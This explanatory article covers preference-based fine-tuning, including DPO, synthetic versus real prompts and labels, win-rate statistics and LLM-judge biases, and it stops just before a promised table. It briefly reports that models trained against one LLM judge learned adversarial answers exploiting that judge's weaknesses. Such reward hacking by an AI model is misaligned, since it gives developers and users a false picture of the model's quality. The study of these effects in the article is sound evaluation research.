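# Does synthetic or unrealistic training data make preference-tuned language models less useful?

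## What preference data is, and what can be synthetic or unrealistic in it

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, each pair with a judgement of which answer is better. The technique was central to the first widely used chat assistants, and developers still use it. At first, people wrote many of the requests and made all of the judgements. Language models can now do both, and can also write the answers and the user's side of the conversation. Researchers disagree about whether training on such material makes a model less useful to real people.

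### From web text to preference pairs

Training starts with pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well from the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is often bad at helping someone who has asked for something, which is a different task.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability of those answers. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on these methods explains that developers usually leave the user's words out of the calculation so that the model learns how to respond, not how to ask. SFT requires someone to produce a good answer to every prompt, which is hard. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier for both people and models, and *Preference Data*,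 a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the subject, treats this as a core reason why comparisons work so well.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. They used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons; for each, a labeler ranked four to nine model answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. For reinforcement learning, they used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

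Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 with a fully published training procedure, used about a million SFT examples, most of them synthetic, and then about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*. It then went through a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Later reasoning models and coding agents use far more of their training computation for reinforcement learning, and preference tuning is one of several training methods.

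### One pair, two routes

In Lambert's example of a preference pair, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A is that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, which it identifies as Rayleigh scattering. Answer B is that the colour comes from the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks A. The dataset stores the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner, A) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser, B). The label records only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

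That label only ranks A above B, so A need not be the best possible answer, or even a correct one. A model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong if one is less wrong.

The older route from this pair to a better assistant runs through a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by swapping the last layer for one with a single output. To connect such scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

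$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs. If A is the preferred response, the loss is 0.31 with the scores 1.5 and 0.5. With the scores swapped, it would be 1.31, and the training step would raise A's score relative to B's.

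Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It places every answer to a prompt on one scale, but if a dataset pools people with opposed tastes, a single scale may not fit their preferences.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes fresh answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT it was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

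$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there partly because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. A reward model that has learned from questions about the sky will still put out a score for a reply to an angry customer, and nothing guarantees that the score means much.

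In 2023 a shorter route appeared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and noticed that its best solution fixes a relation between reward and probability. In that solution, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the separate reward model is no longer necessary. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

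$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over it. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was at the start of training. $\rho(y_w)$ is the ratio for the chosen answer and $\rho(y_l)$ is the ratio for the rejected one. The other symbols are as before.

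Suppose the reference model gives answer A a log-probability of −40 and answer B one of −38, so the vaguer answer, B, is more likely before training. Both ratios start at 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. After some training, A rises to −38 and B falls to −41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in each step. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

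Suppose A had dropped to −42 and B to −45. The bracket would again equal 0.5 and the loss would be the same, even though the model had become *less* likely to give the answer the annotator liked. This happens in real training runs. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes both probabilities falling, with the rejected answer's falling faster, which leaves the model more likely to produce answers that nobody compared. He adds that the practical damage is not well known.

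Reinforcement learning and DPO use the same file of pairs differently. In reinforcement learning, the pairs train the reward model, and the language model then learns from text that it writes itself. Ordinary DPO generates nothing during training. The model learns only from the answers in the file, so it matters a good deal who wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues envisaged pairs sampled from the reference model, and when the pairs came from elsewhere, they first fine-tuned on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. In the comparisons that Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, but he considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

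### Which parts a machine can supply

Each part of a preference pair can come from a person or a model, so the term "synthetic preference data" can refer to several kinds of data.

The prompts in preference data can be synthetic or unrealistic. OpenAI's labelers wrote the earliest InstructGPT prompts themselves, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely submitted prompts that looked like instructions. Later prompts came from customers trying early versions of the model in a web interface. A language model can also write prompts by varying a few seed examples.

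Even what most people call human preference data normally consists of human judgements about machine-written answers. In InstructGPT, for example, labelers compared answers written by models. So the question about answers is usually which model should write them. Answers can be on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the model in training or a close relative of it, or off-policy, meaning they come from other models or from people.

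A label can come from an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. These labels are called AI feedback. The earliest large documented use was Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model read two answers and a written principle and chose between the answers. A label can also come from how the pair was made, with no judge involved. Lambert describes asking a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once requiring every sentence to start with the letter g and once without that requirement. The two poems are then labeled as answers to the request with the requirement, the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

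For longer conversations, preference data also includes the user's later turns. When a person labels a conversation as it unfolds, it normally continues from the answer they chose, so someone has to write the next message. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, can write these messages instead, at any hour and in any quantity.

### Synthetic, unrealistic, low-quality

Data is synthetic if a model produced the prompt, the answer, the label or the user's turns. It is realistic if it is distributed like what the model will handle in use, whoever produced it. It is high quality if the answers are good and the labels are right. Data can easily have one of these properties without the others, as the example of an imaginary parcel company building a support assistant can show.

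Suppose the company hires careful graduates to write five thousand questions about parcels and to compare answers to them. The graduates write full sentences, ask one thing at a time and always include the tracking number. Real customers type "still nothing??" and give no other details. Humans wrote the whole dataset and the labels may be excellent, but it is unsuitable because a model trained on it gets almost no practice in asking for a missing tracking number.

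Or suppose the company counts the topics, lengths, typing errors and omissions in a month of real messages, then has a language model generate new messages in the same proportions. If the company's own support staff cannot tell these from real ones, the messages are realistic, even though they are synthetic because no customer wrote them.

Finally, the company could use real messages but pay its labelers by the click, which leads them to choose the longer answer without reading either. The resulting dataset would be bad even though it is realistic and comes from humans.

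Whether data is realistic also depends on what the model will be used for. The pair about the blue sky is realistic for a school tutor but irrelevant to the parcel company. Judgements can be unrealistic too. Ouyang and colleagues caution that their labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts, and had to infer from the text alone what those users wanted.

### Two expectations

Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that human data was the only workable kind when the first of these models appeared. That changed quickly after 2022, as models roughly as capable as GPT-4 became reliable enough to write and judge training data. Synthetic answers have since largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For preference data, academic studies find synthetic data about as good as human data, but frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive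 moat". Their spending is evidence that they believe human data is better, but it doesn't measure whether it is, since the balance of human and AI labels in their latest models is not public.

A model trained on artificial data may be less useful for real requests. Generated prompts may be tidier than real ones, simulated users may be more patient, and a judge's preferences may differ from those of the people it stands in for. InstructGPT provides some early, indirect support for this concern. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public research tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with their own SFT model, trained on those 13,000 prompts. On requests from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the FLAN model's answer to the SFT model's only about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%. Ouyang and colleagues attributed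 this partly to public datasets favouring tasks that are easy to score. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The SFT model had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, but that similarity is more or less what makes training data realistic. Because FLAN and T0 were collections of existing research tasks rather than generated requests, the result is evidence that unrealistic data makes models less useful, but not that synthetic data does.

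One might instead expect generated data to be cleaner, cheaper and at least as useful. It is clearly cheaper. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of one from a strong model at under a cent. Human labels are also noisy. OpenAI's screened and trained labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If models now write better answers than most people can, that may matter a lot, because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers dominates the outcome of DPO.

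Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. People make scattered mistakes, whereas an AI judge tends to repeat the same one. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but more data won't correct a judge that always favours the more confident answer, so being cheaper does not by itself make AI labels the better choice. The rule is rough, because human annotators also share weaknesses, such as a liking for long answers and flattery.

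## How to measure whether a tuned model is useful

Suppose the parcel company trains its support assistant on the graduates' tidy questions and holds back 500 of them as a test. The assistant will probably do well because the test questions are just as tidy, but the company won't learn how it handles messages like "still nothing??". If the company then tries a second dataset made from real messages, the tidy dataset may even score higher because the test resembles it. To find out which data is better, a developer therefore has to choose a measure based on the requests the model will meet in use before comparing datasets, and keep that measure the same for each one.

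Research comparisons can have a mild form of this problem. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They tested helpfulness on prompts from the same Anthropic dataset on which they had modelled the structure of their synthetic conversations. The resemblance may have helped the synthetic data, but it can't be decisive, because Anthropic's own human preference pairs resemble the test even more closely, and models trained on them did worse than models trained on another human collection.

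### Win rates and sample size

The usual measure is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a competing answer. The competing answer can come from the untuned model or a rival model, or it can be a stored reference answer, and a win rate means little unless the reader knows which was used. The win rate also doesn't reflect the size of each win, so a slightly better-phrased answer counts as much as a correct answer that beats a wrong one.

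Win rates are noisy because any test uses only a sample of possible prompts. For $n$ independent comparisons and a win rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 600 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is 4 percentage points. A result of 51% is compatible with anything from 47% to 55%, so it can't be distinguished from 50%. A result of 58% has a range of 54% to 62%, which excludes 50%. Telling 51% from 50% would take about 9,600 comparisons. Two popular test sets are much smaller. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard has 500, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

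Trying many datasets and reporting only the best result also inflates the reported win rate. If a developer trains ten equally good models and tests each on 600 comparisons, the highest win rate will on average be about 3 points too high, purely by luck.

### A judge's agreement with people and with itself

At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human label, 600 human comparisons cost at least $600, and the developer has to pay again for every new model. Most researchers use an LLM judge instead. Banerjee and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. To check the judge, two of the researchers judged 50 of the same helpfulness comparisons, following the same instructions. They agreed with each other on 80% of the comparisons, and the judge agreed with one of them on 72% and with the other on 76%.

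Raw agreement can mislead, since two judges who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall rate of picking each side. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if two people each pick the tuned model 60% of the time, chance agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of $0.28/0.48 = 0.58$, the same value Banerjee and colleagues report for their two annotators. Kappa between the judge and each annotator was 0.43 for one and 0.50 for the other.

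Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one side wins nearly every comparison. Banerjee and colleagues also compared their judge with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on far more helpfulness comparisons. The two models agreed 84% of the time, more often than the two people did, but kappa was only 0.44, probably because both models picked the same side in most comparisons and so would often agree by chance.

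Fifty comparisons are too few to show that the judge is nearly as good as a person, because each agreement figure has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, so matching that level of agreement is not much of an achievement. The annotators, like InstructGPT's labelers, had not written the requests themselves.

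Banerjee and colleagues also measured the self-consistency of Qwen-3-32B, the model that labelled their synthetic training pairs. It voted 32 times on each helpfulness pair, with the answers in random order, and on average 91.9% of the votes matched the majority for the pair. This figure doesn't measure agreement with people, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be almost perfectly self-consistent.

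The difference between noise and bias matters in testing too. Suppose users would prefer the tuned model 60% of the time, and the judge gets a random quarter of comparisons wrong. The measured win rate will be about $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 55\%$. Random mistakes pull the result towards 50% and can hide a real improvement, but unlike a consistent bias, they don't make a worse model look better.

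### Length, style and family resemblance

The best-known bias of this kind is towards long answers, which lets a model raise its win rate by writing more. To counter this, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The regression is then used to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. The estimate can be bad when a model writes almost only long answers, because the regression then has few short ones to learn from. AlpacaEval does not check for this, according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024).

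It isn't clear how much of the length bias remains in current judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in any of its 21 judges on MT-Bench, a small set of hand-written test questions, but warns against generalising from that one set-up. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used a different test and found a bias related to verbosity in all five of the 2026 judges. It also found that position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict, had almost disappeared from those judges. A developer can at least report answer lengths next to win rates, which takes little extra work.

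LLM judges also tend to prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, not because it prefers its own writing. The paper proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. The bias varies between judges. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for answer quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models barely did so, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

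Model judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. They kept the family that wrote the answers fixed and changed the judge, so that a strong family would not look biased for correctly preferring its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. The average difference was 6.7 points, larger than the margin of error from 600 comparisons.

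Familiarity may explain part of this. Text from the same family was more predictable to the judge, and accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the effect. Preference tuning alone does not seem to make judges favor predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small model families through SFT and DPO. The models' short stories became more predictable, but their preference as judges for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one point.

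### Preference leakage

In comparisons of human and synthetic training data, the most awkward bias is a judge model's preference for its students, meaning models trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the title term for inflated scores that arise when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers. They then compared these students in pairs, with the teachers as judges.

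The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a fraction of that average. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, its average is 50% and its score is 10/50, or 20%. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were more distant members of the same families. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was about zero when the teachers judged, so leakage doesn't always occur.

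The 23.6% score above came from students trained with SFT on the teachers' answers. The score was 5.2% when the students learned from human-written examples and the teachers only labelled preference pairs for DPO. A judge's labels therefore seem to pass on much less of its style to a student than its answers do. The judges could not recognise their students' writing better than chance, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not help. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage in one of the two pairs that showed it clearly.

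Later findings are less uniform. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained small models on dental hygiene coaching examples from Claude and found no judge that met their criterion for favouring models trained on data from the judge's own family. Their test had only 200 scenarios and no expert grading, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge for training and an independent one for evaluation. This is a sensible rule in general, and Banerjee and colleagues followed it by using a Qwen model to label their pairs and an OpenAI model to judge the results.

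Evaluating a model with a different judge from the one used in training does not fully protect against adversarial answers, meaning answers that exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one judge learned to write such answers, which also scored well on Arena-Hard with a different judge.

### Real requests and checklists

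A benchmark with unrepresentative prompts remains unrepresentative even with a better judge. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that AlpacaEval included questions as simple as what the capital of Australia is and more than 20 requests for recipes. Their alternative has 1,024 tasks from real conversations between people and chatbots. For each task, two language models drafted a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay has the length the user asked for, and people reviewed the checklist. An LLM judge works through the checklist before it scores an answer from 1 to 10 or compares two answers. In comparisons, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

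At least one preference-tuned model ranked differently against a larger model depending on the test. Llama 3 8B tuned with SimPO, a relative of DPO, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, well above the 34.4% of the much larger Llama 3 70B. On WildBench, the larger model scored higher, 60.4 to 53.9. The tuning was still useful, since the 8B model scored 45.7 on WildBench without it, but the AlpacaEval result overstated how good the tuned model was.

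WildBench's tasks are real but not a fair sample of what people ask. Lin and colleagues removed messages under ten tokens (such as "Still nothing??"), conversations of more than five turns, everything not in English, and tasks that three models all rated easy. Checklists don't remove a judge's bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the bias was milder than in direct comparisons but still shifted scores on a medical test by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

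### People as the measure

Asking people directly avoids the biases of LLM judges. The cheaper way is to have raters compare pairs of answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did. Researchers learn more by having people work on a task with the assistant and measuring whether it helps them, as some have done with assistants trained against simulated users. These task studies are slow and usually small, and a task the researchers invent may be as unrealistic as an invented prompt.

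Chatbot Arena collects human judgements on a much larger scale. Visitors ask whatever they like and vote on the answers, and the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. But its visitors are disproportionately software developers, and they may vote on an answer without having used it. Companies that enter models can also game the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Such private testing allows a company to publish only its luckiest score. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

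Singh and colleagues also tested how training on arena data affects benchmark scores. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with arena conversations as 0%, 30% or 70% of the data and a proprietary mix as the rest. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the opponent, the three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

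Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, because the gains did not carry over to MMLU. They also found that 7.3% of the arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a model trained on one month's prompts has already seen part of the next month's test. But MMLU is a poor test for overfitting here, because few people would expect training on conversations to improve exam scores. A gain on arena prompts is what realistic data should provide for a developer whose users resemble the arena's. Preference leakage is a possible third explanation, because the judge was an OpenAI model and the training data may have included answers from OpenAI's models, which take part in the arena.

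Testing the model on real requests from an unrelated source, with a judge from another company, would help to separate these explanations. If most of the gain remained, it would be due to realistic data, but if it disappeared, the model had mainly learned to score well in the arena.

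## Choosing prompts: real user requests or generated ones

InstructGPT provided early evidence that the choice of prompts matters. On requests from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN 78% of the time and to those of GPT-3 tuned on T0 79% of the time (both ±4 points). Ouyang and colleagues attributed the gap to the academic prompts in FLAN and T0, partly because public datasets rarely have the variety of requests that real users make.

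But InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning on human preferences, and the FLAN and T0 models had not. The SFT model, which had no reinforcement learning either, is a fairer comparison. It still won more than two thirds of the time against each of them, so most of the advantage didn't depend on reinforcement learning. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because contractors wrote new answers to train the SFT model, while the answers for FLAN and T0 came from existing research datasets. The academic data still helped. On a quality scale from 1 to 7, the models tuned on it scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in its prompt.

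### The same model, two sets of prompts

A cleaner test changes only the prompts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA ran one in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, starting from a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through SFT. One set of prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. A language model generated the other set, following the methods behind two earlier synthetic datasets. For each prompt, the SFT model wrote several answers and a large NVIDIA reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a random other answer became the rejected one. They then trained one copy of the model with DPO on each set of pairs, and used the same reward model to compare both copies with the SFT model.

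| Test prompts | Win rate after LMSYS prompts | Win rate after synthetic prompts | Average reward (LMSYS / synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, validation | 71.9 ± 2.0% | 69.6 ± 0.8% | 5.498 / 5.465 |
| LMSYS, held-out test | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 67.3 ± 1.0% | 5.503 / 5.487 |
| AlpacaEval | 71.6 ± 2.0% | 73.3 ± 1.1% | 5.600 / 5.635 |

On held-out LMSYS prompts, the model trained on real prompts won by about 3 points. This test favours that model, since its training prompts also came from LMSYS. The SFT stage had used LMSYS prompts too, and Sun and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its score on LMSYS validation prompts. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on synthetic prompts did slightly better. The error margins of the two win rates overlap there. The difference in average reward is larger than its error margins on AlpacaEval, but not on the held-out LMSYS prompts. AlpacaEval may favour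 the model trained on synthetic prompts, because its many simple questions may resemble generated ones.

The model tuned on either set of prompts beat the SFT model on roughly 70% of test prompts. The difference of 2 or 3 points between the two sets is small compared with that improvement, and which set did better depended on the test. A reward model did all the judging, so we don't know whether people would notice the difference.

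LMSYS prompts also aren't typical of what people ask a commercial assistant. *How2Everything* (2026) sorted the requests in LMSYS and in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, by type and found that both mixes differed systematically from the one OpenAI reports for ChatGPT itself. If the parcel company trained on LMSYS prompts, it would be using requests from real users that aren't realistic examples of what its own customers ask.

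### How a model writes prompts

The simplest method of generating prompts starts from seed examples. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) at Meta used it to test how well a Llama 3 8B base model could perform with only 9,000 labelled examples. They drew three to five prompts at random from a pool of 5,000 and showed them to the base model, which wrote a similar one. They repeated this and removed duplicates, which left 100 million prompts.

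These prompts were skewed towards common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle. Long, complex or specialised requests, such as a medical question with detailed symptoms and lab results, were scarce. To correct the skew, Yasunaga and colleagues represented each prompt by the numbers the base model computes internally when reading it. They then sorted the 100 million prompts into a million clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. In each round of training, they selected 50,000 clusters and took one unused prompt from each.

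Suppose the parcel company generates 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 ask where a parcel is and fall into 10 clusters. The other 1,000 are about customs forms, damaged goods and so on, and fall into 90 clusters. A random draw of 50 messages will contain about 45 that ask where a parcel is. If the company instead draws one message from each of 50 random clusters, about five will ask that.

In ALMA, the model learned by imitating the best of 200 sampled answers to each prompt, not from preference pairs. With clustering, its average score from a separate reward model rose from 7.79 to 7.89 across five benchmarks. The largest gain was on MT-Bench, from 7.23 to 7.47, and the smallest were about 0.04. Yasunaga and colleagues give no margins of error, and MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, so this is weak evidence at best that clustering helps.

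Clustering also has limits that benchmark scores wouldn't show. It can't supply a kind of request that the model never generated, and if nine in ten real customers do ask where their parcel is, the clustered sample is less realistic than the random one. Realism also depends on the seeds, and many of ALMA's were probably not user requests, because they came from Daring-Anteater, one of the two datasets whose methods Sun and colleagues copied to make their synthetic prompts.

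A second method replaces the seeds with a list of topics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical version. NVIDIA asked a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, for broad topics and subtopics of each, and added some by hand, for a total of 3,000. Mixtral then wrote questions and writing tasks about each topic. Its first questions were usually very short, so NVIDIA had it rewrite them to be more detailed and specific. NVIDIA also used lists of 17,000 keywords for mathematics and 12,000 for programming. It attached requirements to some prompts, such as answering in three paragraphs.

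Prompts generated from a topic list can differ from real requests in at least two ways. Rare subjects get as many prompts as common ones unless the developer weights the topics, and the rewriting step adds details that a hurried user would leave out. NVIDIA found a sign of this difference when it used its reward model to score Mixtral's answers to generated prompts and to real ones from LMSYS. The answers to generated prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, and NVIDIA inferred that the real prompts were harder. Vague or unsafe requests could also have lowered the LMSYS scores. NVIDIA mixed LMSYS prompts into its training data to better match real requests.

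Personas are another way to vary the output. The developer describes a person, such as a retired nurse who is sending medicine to her son in Canada, and asks the model what that person would write. This can produce requests that a topic list would miss. However, the model may put the whole description into the message, whereas a real customer would rarely mention that she is a retired nurse.

The last method gives a finished chat model only the marker that opens each user's turn in its training text. The model continues with something a user might plausibly write, and can then answer it. Magpie, a 2024 method that Yasunaga and colleagues mention, gets training data from Llama 3 Instruct this way. It needs no seeds or topics, but it gives the developer little control. The prompts will reflect the conversations Llama 3 was trained on, and few of those are likely to be about parcels.

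### Reasons to generate prompts anyway

Logs of real requests contain only what users have already asked. If new customs rules take effect next month, the parcel company has no messages about them yet, but it can generate some now. NVIDIA argued more generally that generated prompts let a developer control the mix of tasks, topics and instructions. More than 98% of the data it used for Nemotron-4's SFT and preference tuning was synthetic, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples.

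Privacy is another reason. Real messages contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and a model can leak what it learned from them. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to a procedure, so that no single entry has much influence on the result. A procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and any set $S$ of possible results,

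$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding or removing one entry can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.6, apart from $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 4$, the limit is about 55. The guarantee covers one entry at a time, so it is weaker for a customer who has written twenty messages.

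A developer can fine-tune a model on private prompts with this protection and then have it write new prompts. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, used public prompts instead, so that they could use the whole noise budget to protect the private preferences. They grouped the private preference pairs into clusters that reflected similar tastes and trained a small reward model on each cluster, adding noise at every stage. A language model then wrote five answers to each public prompt. A reward model, picked at random in proportion to the size of its cluster, labeled the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected.

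In one test, the private data was OpenAssistant, a collection of about 14,000 preference annotations, and the public prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 mostly model-written instructions. Gao and Yang trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred answers in OpenAssistant's test set. Its win rate was 11.9% after training on the new pairs at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 8.2% after training on the real pairs without privacy protection.

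Much of that gain seems to come from the model that wrote the answers. When Gao and Yang trained Llama 3 8B instead, the win rate was 60.3% with answers from a Qwen model and 42.3% with answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training on the unprotected real pairs gave 59.1%. They report that their method still did better than training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same answer generator. Unfamiliar prompts therefore need not ruin a preference dataset, but this experiment can't show that they are as good as the company's own.

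### Problems with checkable answers

Generated prompts have another advantage when a program can check the answers, because the developer doesn't need annotators or an LLM judge. But these prompts are often unlike anything a user would ask. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such problems helps with other tasks. They generated problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 problems about whether a path connects two points and 500 about finding the shortest path. They used SFT on worked solutions, DPO, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem.

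Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on eight existing benchmark tasks. The table gives some of the scores for Llama, in percent. In these runs, the reinforcement learning rewarded correct steps as well as correct final answers.

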